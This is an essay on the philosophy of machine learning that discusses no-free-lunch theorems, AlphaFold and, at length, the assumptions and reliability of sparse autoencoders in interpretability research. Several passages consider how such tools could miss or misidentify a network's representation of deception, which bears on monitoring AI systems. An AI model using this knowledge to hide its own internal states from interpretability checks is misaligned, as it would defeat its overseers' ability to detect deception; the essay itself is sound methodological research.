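In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) uses the no-free-lunch theorems to argue against what the essay calls the theory-free ideal, the belief that scientists should minimize theoretical input to research or remove it altogether. Andrews distinguishes this ideal from the sensible rule that a theory should not decide the answer in advance. A report by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, which Andrews quotes, describes machine learning as searching for patterns "without taking into account anything about where the data came from". The hope of doing without theory is older than big data. In 1985 the biologists Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin complained of researchers who expected correlations to let the data "speak to them". Anderson later expressed a similar hope.

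Andrews argues that machine learning is a form of induction, since it extends patterns from a limited set of examples to new ones. Hume showed that induction requires assumptions beyond the examples, and the theorems confirm this for algorithms. Machine learning therefore requires theory. Andrews also argues that scientists who think otherwise still have assumptions but hide them and cannot criticise them.

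Andrews's example of the harm comes from single-cell biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in up to millions of cells. Many of them use the programs t-SNE and UMAP to reduce these measurements to a flat map, and interpret clumps on the map as groups of related cells. They recommend the procedure partly because it involves little human input. In 2021 Tara Chari and Lior Pachter applied it to data whose shape they already knew. The resulting map did not show that shape, and it showed groups that did not exist.

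This example supports Andrews's claim about hidden assumptions better than the claim about missing theory. Plotting data with thousands of dimensions on a page inevitably distorts them, however much biology the researcher knows, and the program's designers decided which distances to distort. Chari and Pachter exposed the error with a shape whose correct outline they knew, which required no biology. But they recommend naming the features of interest beforehand, which is closer to a local theory.

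The main weakness in Andrews's argument is the step from assumptions to theory. Andrews uses "theory" broadly, for any knowledge or conception of the thing under study. The theorems imply only that a learner must favour some functions over others. The copier does that even if its programmer does not know what A, B and C are.

Termine and colleagues, who use "theory" only for knowledge of a field, showed in 2024 how differently such knowledge can enter a model. In the standard equations for an epidemic, the number of infected people I changes at the rate

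dI/dt = βSI/N − γI,

where S is the number still susceptible, N is the population, and β and γ are the rates of infection and removal. The full model has no path from recovered back to susceptible, because its makers believed that the infection leaves people immune. They could not have written the equations without some view about immunity. By contrast, an engineer can train a network to predict cancer risk from age with the same measure of error that she would use for predicting incomes.

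Diagnosis from brain scans has moved in the same direction. Researchers used to choose measurements such as the thickness of the cortex because neuroscience had linked them to particular disorders. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, learn their own features from the pixels. They still assume that a local pattern is worth detecting wherever it appears in the image, but this assumption is about images in general and works equally well for ordinary photographs.

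Termine and colleagues do not consider the finished model free of theory, because the concepts curators use to label a database affect what the model learns, even if the engineer never thinks about them. They call this "theory-infection". Scientists also bring in theory when they judge a finished model. In 2011 Emidio Capriotti and Russ Altman trained a program to separate mutations that cause cancer from harmless ones, using 51 numbers for each mutation. They then checked which biological processes were associated with the mutations it classed as causing cancer. Processes that experiments had already linked to cancer, including growth, scored high, so biologists could connect the program's output with what they knew.

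### Local assumptions and a general one

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that a rule whose only input is data must have a built-in bias, but they argue that most standard algorithms also take assumptions as input. In Bayesian learning, for example, a researcher supplies a prior, which states how probable she thinks each hypothesis is before she sees the data. The algorithm combines the prior with the data, and its output is undefined without a prior. Similarly, a researcher who uses cross-validation has to supply the models to compare. Such algorithms can be justified relative to the assumptions they are given. If one of the candidate models is good, cross-validation will tend to find it, whereas a method that keeps the worst performer will not.

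Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on a point by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Hume argued as if every inductive inference rested on the same assumption, that nature is uniform. But every inference may need some assumption without all of them needing the same one, just as everyone has a mother but no one is the mother of everyone. A biologist can then defend her own assumption about dyed DNA without defending a claim about the whole universe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that her defence will rest on further inductions with further assumptions, and so on. Their reply justifies algorithms for people who have a model to supply, but it offers less to someone who turned to the data because she had no idea what to assume.

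Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, propose a general preference for simplicity as the learner's assumption. They think it suits most real data, so one flexible learner can handle very different problems. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A very short program can produce a million alternating zeros and ones, but for most strings no program is much shorter than the string itself. At most one in 1,024 strings of zeros and ones can be shortened by 11 digits or more.

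A trained classifier can be treated as a way to compress the answers to a set of questions. Written out plainly, the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions take 10,000 binary digits, or bits. Suppose that a classifier gives 90 per cent probability to one answer each time and is right nine times in ten. An efficient code uses log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits for each answer the classifier gets right and log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.32 for each it gets wrong. That averages about 0.47 bits per answer, or about 4,700 bits in total. If a description of the classifier takes fewer than the 5,300 bits saved, the answers have been compressed.

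Conversely, random answers almost never compress, so on a large enough set of them no classifier of limited size can do noticeably better than chance. This is Goldblum and colleagues' version of the no-free-lunch theorem, and it explains why the original looks so bleak, since averaging over all functions means averaging almost entirely over noise. When Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the answers in real data sets, the compression was large enough for them to reject the idea that the answers were random.

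They also tested whether networks have the same preference. They rearranged tables about airline delays and ad clicks into images and gave them to convolutional networks, which favoured the correct answers over random ones even though nothing in the tables resembled a picture. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave much higher probability to simple number sequences than to complex ones. Larger versions had a stronger preference, and even language models with random weights had it to some extent.

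This is a good argument that one weak assumption is enough for much of prediction, but it leaves two difficulties. First, Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for "grue" and none for "green", "all emeralds are grue" is a shorter description than "all emeralds are green". Changing the language alters every length by at most a fixed amount, so the effect fades as data accumulate, but it can determine which hypothesis is favored when data are few. Second, the evidence that data are simple comes from data sets that people have already collected, often because they expected to find a pattern, and expecting the next data set to be simple as well is another induction.

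A preference for simplicity also doesn't help us choose between the two programmers' descriptions, because the formulas that turn z₁ and z₂ into w₁ and w₂ are short, and both descriptions give the same pictures with the same probabilities. A preference strong enough for good prediction may therefore be too weak to identify what produced the data. The transformer, for example, predicted orbits without Newton's law.

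### How much AlphaFold's designers built in

Andrews's example of success is AlphaFold 2, the program with which Google DeepMind predicted the shapes of proteins in 2020. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. If changes at two places in the chain tend to occur together across related proteins in many species, the two places probably touch in the folded shape. AlphaFold 2's designers gave it comparisons of related proteins, along with known structures of similar proteins. They also built part of the network to handle positions in space and penalised predictions that violated the geometry of chemical bonds. Andrews rightly calls this deeply theory-laden, and Termine and colleagues also treat it as an exception to their account.

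AlphaFold 3 is evidence that some of this theory was unnecessary. Josh Abramson, John Jumper and colleagues described the program in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024). They greatly reduced the part of the network that processes comparisons between species, and replaced the part that handled positions in space with a diffusion model, which starts from randomly scattered atoms and moves them step by step into place. The diffusion model needs no special treatment of amino acids and no penalties for broken bond geometry during training. The new program was more accurate on many tasks and also covered DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

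AlphaFold 3's designers supplied some of the missing knowledge through the training data. A protein has the same shape whichever way up it is. AlphaFold 2's designers built this fact into the network. AlphaFold 3's designers instead trained their network on randomly rotated and shifted structures, so it had to learn the fact, but they needed to know it themselves to produce the rotations. The diffusion model also tended to invent neat structure for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. To discourage this, the designers added shapes predicted by a version of AlphaFold 2, which represented such parts as long loose ribbons. AlphaFold 3 still produced the mirror image of a molecule in about 4 per cent of cases on one benchmark, and it sometimes placed atoms on top of each other.

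The two programs differ in several ways, so comparing them is not a controlled test of how much theory a given amount of data can replace. The comparison does show that a program can predict well without detailed assumptions about bonds, though it makes some errors that those assumptions would have prevented. The designers kept the comparisons between species, and the training structures came from decades of laboratory work on proteins.

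### Whether these assumptions are theories

Assumptions vary in strength, as even the eight functions show. A learner that allows only the two constant functions gives yes for C a probability of 1 once it has seen yes for A. If it then sees no for B, none of its functions fits. A learner that gives the constant functions probability 1/4 each and the others 1/12 each puts the chance of a third yes at 3/4 after two yeses, and at 1/2 after a yes and a no. The data can overrule this second learner's assumption, which is a good reason to call it weaker. This counts against Andrews's claim that induction cannot be more or less theoretical because it always needs both theory and observation, though Andrews is right that no learner can do without assumptions.

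"Theory" is the right word for the belief that infection leaves people immune, or that chemical bonds have certain lengths, because such a belief is about particular kinds of things and someone could defend it with evidence about them. "Inductive bias" is a better term for a preference for smooth curves or short programs. An engineer may adopt such a preference because it has worked on unrelated problems, so calling it a theory would misleadingly suggest that she knows something about proteins or brains.

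The same formula can express an inductive bias or a theory about the system under study, depending on what someone wants to conclude from it. An engineer who penalises large sums because doing so improves her predictions has an inductive bias, and she can judge it by those predictions. If she also claims to have recovered the real sources, she is assuming that those sources are sparse, and she needs evidence for that assumption other than the penalty itself.

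## What a sparse autoencoder assumes about a network

Sparsity is only one of the assumptions in the formulas of a sparse autoencoder. Let x be the list of activations that the network computes at one layer for one word of a text. The encoder turns x into a longer list z, with one number for each latent:

z = f(Wx + b)

W is a table of weights with one row per latent. The computer multiplies each activation by the matching weight in a latent's row, adds up the products, and then adds that latent's constant from b. In the simplest design, f replaces negative results with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations from z:

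x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Here m is the number of latents, each d is a list as long as x, and c is another constant. If x is a point in a space with as many dimensions as it has numbers, each d is a direction in that space. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make the loss,

|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ),

as small as possible on average over millions of words. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latent activations, and λ sets how much it counts. Bricken and colleagues also fixed the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise training could double each d and halve each z, which would halve the penalty without making anything sparser.

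### Assumptions in the formulas

The decoder can only add up fixed directions in varying amounts. Someone who interprets the latents as concepts therefore assumes that each concept is a direction, and that more of the concept means moving further along it. Some concepts don't seem to work this way. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. An autoencoder needs several latents to cover a circle, and none of them would stand for the whole week. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a 2026 study, contrasts sparse autoencoders with methods that treat concepts as points. These methods rebuild activations as mixtures of the points, so the result always lies within the shape the points enclose.

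The penalty adds the assumption that few concepts are present at once. Researchers choose its weight, λ, and the choice affects the latents' values. Suppose x lies along a single direction at strength s, so one latent, with value z, is enough to reconstruct it. The loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2. With λ = 1, z is 2.5 for a concept of strength 3, and zero for any concept weaker than 0.5.

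Researchers have devised other activation rules partly to avoid this understatement. The TopK rule keeps the k largest latents for each word and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty, but it gives a comma as many latents as a technical term. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and leaves values above it unchanged, while the training penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that both rules rely on the further assumption that a concept is not usually both weakly active and important.

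The designer also chooses the number of latents, the layer and the training text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), for example, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained on layer 8 of the small version of GPT-2, an early language model, using 300 million tokens of web text in passages of at most 128 tokens. Their latents can't show what the network computes only in later layers, and they are unlikely to capture anything that appears only in long conversations.

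### An animal latent that misses dogs

The sparsity assumption can distort even concepts that are sparse directions. Suppose a network represents "animal" by a direction a and "dog" by a perpendicular direction d, both of length 1. A text about a cat produces the activations a, and a text about a dog produces a + d, because every dog is an animal.

An autoencoder with two latents could learn the directions a and d. Both latents would then be 1 on the dog text, and their sum in the penalty would be 2. The autoencoder could instead learn a and the merged direction (a + d)/√2, which also has length 1. A single latent at √2 then reconstructs the dog text exactly, because √2 × (a + d)/√2 = a + d, and the sum is only 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct every text perfectly, so the merged one has the lower loss because its penalty is smaller.

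The encoder can easily produce this result. If the animal latent's row of weights is a − d, its activation is 1 on the cat text and 1 − 1 = 0 on the dog text. If the merged latent's row is √2 × d, its activation is 0 on the cat text and √2 on the dog text.

The autoencoder now has a latent that responds to every animal except dogs. A researcher who reads the texts that activate it most strongly would find cats, horses and whales, and would reasonably call it "animal". If later layers of the network use the direction a for all animals, she would misunderstand how the network handles dogs. The same thing could happen with a latent for deception if one kind of deception were common enough to get its own latent. Penalizing the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations does not help, since the merged solution activates one latent for a dog where the accurate one activates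 two.

A latent for words beginning with L may fail to respond to "lion" because "lion" has its own latent. Researchers call this feature absorption, and the example comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025).

Leask and colleagues describe a related case. A network represents three colours and three shapes, and six latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. An autoencoder with nine latents can use one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. Merging takes three extra latents here, whereas it takes none in the dog example. A larger autoencoder may therefore reflect less faithfully how the network represents colour and shape, even if its reconstructions are just as good.

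### A theory about how networks store concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use sparse autoencoders to argue that explanations of neural networks are theory-laden. Researchers who use an autoencoder assume that concepts are sparse and linear, even if they think they are learning from the activations without any human theory. They make more assumptions when they frame the problem, choose among trained models and interpret the results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think explanations depend on values, because someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a coarser explanation than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe.

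They think some explanations are better than others. In their view, the steps of a trained network's computation explain its behaviour, and a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's. So an explanation found with a theory-laden instrument can still be right or wrong.

The claim that all observation is theory-laden is general, but the point about autoencoders is specific enough to test. In Franklin's terms, sparsity and linearity are background theory, and no local theory guides the search. But the biologist using the microarray relied on well-established molecular biology, whereas the theory behind the autoencoder is disputed.

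Hindupur and colleagues worked out what each activation rule assumes about how concepts are arranged. In the simplest design, and with JumpReLU, a latent is active for every point on one side of a flat boundary. If activations recorded animal size along a single line, a latent could respond to everything larger than a sheep, but no single latent could respond only to medium-sized animals. These designs therefore assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. TopK assumes that concepts lie at different angles from the origin and all need about the same number of dimensions.

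To test this, they made clusters of points on a plane, each cluster representing a concept, and placed some so that no straight line could separate them from the rest. They scored each latent by F1, which is 1 if the latent responds to every point in a cluster and to nothing else. The simple design and JumpReLU reached 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inseparable one. They also made five clusters that occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 per cent of the variation in a cluster only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

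Hindupur and colleagues then designed an autoencoder, SpaDE, whose latents respond to points near a learned prototype. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. In an image-recognition network, its latents also best matched the ten kinds of picture in the data, with perfect scores for four of them, including French horns and tench, a fish. But SpaDE assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and its latents can become too specialised.

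Hindupur and colleagues conclude that an autoencoder "determines what can be seen at all", which is too strong. The ordinary latents did respond to the inseparable cluster, but they also responded to others, so a researcher would see a blurred version of the concept and might give it the wrong name. The artificial clusters were built to violate the assumptions, so they show only that a wrong assumption can hide a concept. How often this happens in a language model depends on how the model arranges its concepts, which nobody fully knows.

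### Training the same autoencoder again

Training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. If the activations determined the concepts, the seed should not affect which concepts an autoencoder finds. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

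Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one autoencoder with one in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoders or decoders, and the cosine was at least 0.7 in both comparisons.

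The two autoencoders shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the latent matched to it in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it.

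Autoencoders with the older penalty on the sum of activations agreed more often than TopK ones did. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with more latents. This decrease complicates any attempt to list all of a network's concepts by building ever larger autoencoders.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues later reported more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on a layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction. On average, about 75 per cent did, but most latents had a match in either nearly all of the others or almost none.

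Descriptions of the unstable latents mentioned fragments of words 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the stable latents, which more often responded to phrases or broader meanings. Removing unstable latents did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often.

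The unstable latents were not pure noise, because together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every autoencoder. But each training run divided that region differently. As with the two programmers' rotated descriptions of the same pictures, one set of activations can have several equally good descriptions.

The 75 per cent does not contradict the earlier 42 per cent, because Gerasimov and colleagues used another model and a smaller autoencoder, and compared only the decoder directions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) explains how that comparison can mislead. Shuffling the encoder's rows among the latents leaves every decoder direction with a perfect match, but the latents then respond to different inputs. The problem is probably small in practice, because Paulo and Belrose found that encoder and decoder similarity usually went together.

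A bigger worry is that importance is measured by average reconstruction. Removing the latent for a rare concept would hardly affect that average, but someone looking for dangerous behaviour may care most about a concept that is active once in a million words.

### Changing the number of latents

Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. To test whether larger autoencoders merely divide the same concepts more finely, they inserted latents from a larger one into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A latent that lowered the error had added information the smaller autoencoder lacked.

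Enlarging the autoencoder produced both new latents and more specific versions of old ones. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Some of the others resembled several old latents at once. The reconstruction error fell with each increase in size, from 2.72 in the smallest autoencoder to 1.14 in the largest, so the data did not indicate a correct number of latents.

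They then trained a second autoencoder, with only 2,304 latents, on the directions of an autoencoder with 49,152 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. In a test, a language model read descriptions of a latent's parts and picked the correct latent from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

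So the small autoencoders were incomplete, and many latents in the large ones were not basic units. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker, because the second autoencoder also assumes that its data are sparse sums of directions. Its parts explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the latents, and another method might have divided the Einstein latent differently. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

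### Networks and directions that have learned nothing

Even a latent that reappears every time may reflect the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), the retitled version of their study of random networks. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and spread, and trained autoencoders on both versions. As a control, they fed a trained network random noise in place of each word.

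A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, and each description was scored on how well it predicted what activated its latent. In the larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were similar, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the sparse structure comes partly from language itself, because most words and topics are absent from any given sentence. If a text's representation is a sparse sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, multiplying it by a random weight matrix M gives z₁(Md₁) + z₂(Md₂) + …. This changes the directions but not the z's, so the sum is just as sparse. A random network can therefore pass on structure that was already in its input.

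The latents did differ in the variety of words they responded to. In the random networks, most responded to one word or a few, and this changed little from layer to layer. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The result shows that a good description of a latent is not evidence that the network learned the concept. Because of the difference in later layers, Heap and colleagues say the result does not show that autoencoders fail on trained networks.

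Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead. They began with artificial data, in which each data point was a sparse sum of about 20 out of 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as concepts do in real text, each autoencoder explained 71 per cent of the variation. But TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the true directions, and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the others almost none.

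These autoencoders had to find 32 times as many directions as there were dimensions, and the directions were independent of each other, unlike many real concepts. The experiment still shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the right concepts, even when sparsity and linearity both hold.

Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. In one version the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another the encoder did. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction had to stay at or above 0.8.

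Soft-frozen autoencoders explained 79 per cent of the variation, against 85 per cent for ordinary ones, and their latents were almost as easy to describe. They did as well on an editing test in which a researcher changes the latents for "Paris" to make the model place the city in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

"Soft-frozen" is a misleading name for a random baseline, though, because the latents had a great deal of room to learn. The direction 0.8r + 0.6t, where r is the random start and t is a perpendicular concept, satisfies the rule and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

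Strictly frozen autoencoders did clearly worse than ordinary ones on two of the tests. They explained about 60 per cent of the variation, and they scored 0.57 to 0.63 on editing, where ordinary ones scored 0.72 to 0.74. But they nearly matched ordinary ones when a classifier had to detect a concept from a single latent. Among more than 70,000 latents, some will respond to any given concept by chance.

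*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) helps show which of these comparisons to trust. Chanin ran a standard set of tests five times on the same autoencoder, for the layer of Gemma that Korznikov and colleagues mainly used. On the single-latent test, two scores had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues found gaps of 0.001 to 0.07 on this test, so many were too small to interpret. On editing, a difference of 0.004 was enough, and the strictly frozen versions trailed by at least 0.09.

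Chanin also found that an autoencoder's scores on two other tests in the set could fall as it trained longer. The results from the random baselines are therefore at least as much evidence against the tests as against the autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues agree, and describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate the method.

### Using a biased instrument

A biased instrument can still provide evidence, especially if the person using it knows the bias. A biologist using a microarray does not conclude that a gene missing from the slide is inactive. Similarly, someone who knows about absorption can test an "animal" latent on texts about dogs, cats and other specific animals before relying on it.

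A researcher can also compare methods, but agreement is evidence only if the methods are unlikely to share the same error. Two autoencoders with different seeds can agree because both assume sparse directions, so their agreement doesn't support that assumption. A shared seed can also produce agreement. Balagansky and colleagues matched latents between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, and Paulo and Belrose then learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think the good matches probably depended on that. A linear probe assumes directions but not sparsity, and SpaDE replaces directions with distances, so agreement with either would be stronger evidence.

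Interventions test a latent without relying on the penalty that produced it. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a pattern of activations represents something only if the network uses it. Removing the information should make the network worse at relevant tasks, and inserting it into other activations should cause a predictable mistake. Intervention results still need a baseline, since strictly frozen random directions scored about 0.6 on the editing test.

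The most modest way to defend sparse autoencoders is to give up the claim that their latents are the network's own units. Paulo and Belrose regard training an autoencoder as a way of dividing the activation space into useful categories, which people can divide further. On this reading, it is a kind of clustering. Two autoencoders can divide the same layer differently without giving conflicting accounts of the network, just as one geographer can divide a country into ten regions and another into fifty without disagreeing about the country.

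This attitude seems right for someone who wants ideas to test, but it is too pessimistic about the latents that reappeared in nearly all of the 96 autoencoders. Their stability needs explaining, and they may follow real divisions in the activations. Others may follow divisions in the text that a random network would also preserve.

The clustering view also creates a problem for safety. Someone who finds a latent for deception has a lead to follow up, whichever seed produced it. If she finds none, the network may still represent deception, because another seed, a larger autoencoder or a different activation rule might have produced such a latent.

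## How the findings of an open search are tested

A latent can seem to respond to deception by chance. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 replies from a chatbot, half of them deceptive, and checks whether each of an autoencoder's 16,000 latents is more active on one half than on the other. Even if none of the latents has anything to do with deception, about 800 of them will look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If she reads the texts that activate the latents with the strongest results, she will probably find a plausible explanation for several.

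### Chance among 16,000 latents

The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. A latent then needs a p-value below 0.05/16,000, or about 0.000003, and the risk that any irrelevant latent passes is at most 5 per cent. But she will miss real effects. If a latent's true difference between the two halves is three times the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, it would pass the usual test about 85 per cent of the time and the corrected one about 5 per cent of the time.

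A milder correction limits the share of false entries on the list. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses the best-known version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, in a program that looks for latents specific to a language or topic. If the researcher accepts that 5 per cent of her list may be false, she can keep 100 latents as long as the weakest has a p-value of at most 100 × 0.05/16,000, or about 0.0003, which is a hundred times the strict threshold.

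A researcher could also pick the 20 strongest latents and test only those on new replies. If all 20 are irrelevant, on average about one will pass at the 5 per cent level. With a threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025, the expected number of false positives falls to 0.05.

Collecting more data of every kind does not remove the problem. Calude and Longo (2016) proved in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* that very large databases must contain arbitrary correlations, which come from the size of the database and not from what the data are about. They used Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that must appear in any large enough collection. For example, a theorem of Bartel van der Waerden implies that if someone records whether each of nine days was wet or dry, three equally spaced days will always have had the same weather. Eight days can avoid this, as in two wet, two dry, two wet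 and two dry. The nine-day pattern is real, but it does not help forecast the weather on the tenth day.

Such theorems guarantee that some pattern exists, but not which one. If each day's weather were a coin toss, days one, five and nine would match only a quarter of the time, so a person who named those days beforehand could easily be wrong. The result is therefore an objection to stopping once a search finds a correlation, as Anderson recommended, but not to searching and then testing what was found.

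Calude and Longo also infer that most correlations are spurious, because random databases contain them too. This inference is less secure, because we can use random databases to estimate the proportion of spurious correlations in real ones only if real data resemble random data, and Goldblum and colleagues found that the data sets people work with are far from random. But few would dispute Calude and Longo's conclusion that computer searches can enrich the scientific method but cannot replace it.

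### Old data and new data

The researcher has to test the 20 latents on new replies because the old ones, which she used to choose them, can no longer count against them. Counting the old replies as support would be Adler's mistake. Even if all 16,000 latents were irrelevant, the twentieth smallest p-value would be about 20/16,000, or 0.00125, so all 20 would pass the threshold of 0.0025 on the old replies, though probably none would on new ones.

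An open search needs a hypothesis when its findings are tested. During the search, the researcher has only a numbered latent with a high score. Before she looks at the new replies, she has to commit to a claim, for instance that replies on which latent 7,311 is active will be deceptive more often than others. Popper's demand that a hypothesis come before the evidence for it applies to this step, and she can meet it even if she began the search without one.

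Ruling out chance does not always require new data. Jiang and colleagues, in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the replies of ten chatbots to 1,000 prompts by counting how often each of some 65,000 latents was active. Their search suggested that Grok-4, a model from xAI, clarifies ambiguities in a question unusually often. A second language model then judged every reply and put the difference at 20 percentage points. This was not a fresh test, because the judge read the same replies that had produced the idea. But with 1,000 replies from each model, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 2.2 points. The observed difference is about nine standard errors, and five are enough to allow for 65,000 comparisons. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference, although the judge could still share the search's mistakes about what the replies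 have in common.

Another approach is to fix the list of concepts before examining the data. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends generating a very large number of hypotheses and testing them all together. Its autoencoder was trained on an outside collection of texts, so the data under study did not affect which concepts were on the list. The researcher has to correct for the number of hypotheses tested but does not have to set aside half of the data.

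### From latents to claims about headlines

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) carried out all these steps in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* to study which properties of a headline attract clicks. The website Upworthy had shown its readers different headlines for the same article at random and recorded the clicks. The researchers took the most and least successful headline for each article, used about 8,800 of these pairs for the search and kept 4,400 for the test. Some headlines had appeared in several of Upworthy's experiments, so the researchers made sure that none was in both parts.

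The researchers trained two small autoencoders, with 288 latents in all, on embeddings, which are lists of 1,536 numbers that a commercial model produces to represent a text. They then fitted a regression to predict which headline of a pair won. The regression included a penalty that sets most latents' weights to zero, and they adjusted the penalty until exactly 20 latents remained.

The language model GPT-4o named each latent by proposing a concept that distinguished ten headlines on which the latent was strongly active from ten on which it was weakly active. It did this three times per latent, and the researchers kept the name that best predicted the latent's activity on other headlines. For the test, a smaller language model read the 4,400 unused pairs of headlines and marked whether each headline fitted each name. This step did not use the latents, so it tested the claims as worded. A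 second regression included all 20 sets of marks at once, and a name passed if its p-value was below 0.0025.

Fifteen of the 20 names passed. Headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked did better, and headlines that asked the reader a question or dealt with collective responsibility did worse. The same procedure gave 15 successes out of 20 for restaurant reviews and 15 out of 20 for speeches in the US Congress. If all 60 names had been irrelevant, the expected number of successes would have been 0.15. Three rival methods each produced between 20 and 24 successes out of 60.

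Passing the test does not show why a property matters. The property most strongly associated with Republican speakers was the procedural request "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans controlled both chambers from 2005 to 2007, when the speeches were given, so the phrase probably reflects who was running the proceedings rather than Republican opinion. In a Congress controlled by Democrats, it might well be associated with Democratic speakers instead. The unused speeches could not reveal this because they came from the same two years, just as data from an earlier flu season could not show the effect of later changes to Google's search engine.

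*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step so that researchers can hold such background factors fixed, but they have to specify the factors themselves. A researcher who did not think of procedural duties would still get "unanimous consent" at the top of the list.

### What a name adds

A name can be wrong even if its latent is a good predictor. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much the error can cost. Let Z be 1 for texts on which the latent is active and 0 for the rest, and let N be 1 for texts that fit the name and 0 for the rest. Let S be the difference that either one makes to the average outcome, where outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Then

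|S(N) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller of P(N = 0) and P(Z = 0)).

Precision is the share of texts fitting the name that activate the latent, and recall is the share of texts activating the latent that fit the name. Suppose that S(Z) is 0.30, precision is 0.90, recall is 0.85, and both the latent and the concept are absent from 95 per cent of texts. The right-hand side is then 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16, so the name must make a difference of at least 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14.

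This guarantee is useful only for strong effects. In a trial on restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues had ten names written for each latent and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall. The best name for a typical latent scored 0.79. For a name of that quality, the right-hand side is at least 0.21, but all but one of the successful headline properties made a difference of 0.16 or less. The test on new headlines was essential because the guarantee was too weak to validate those names.

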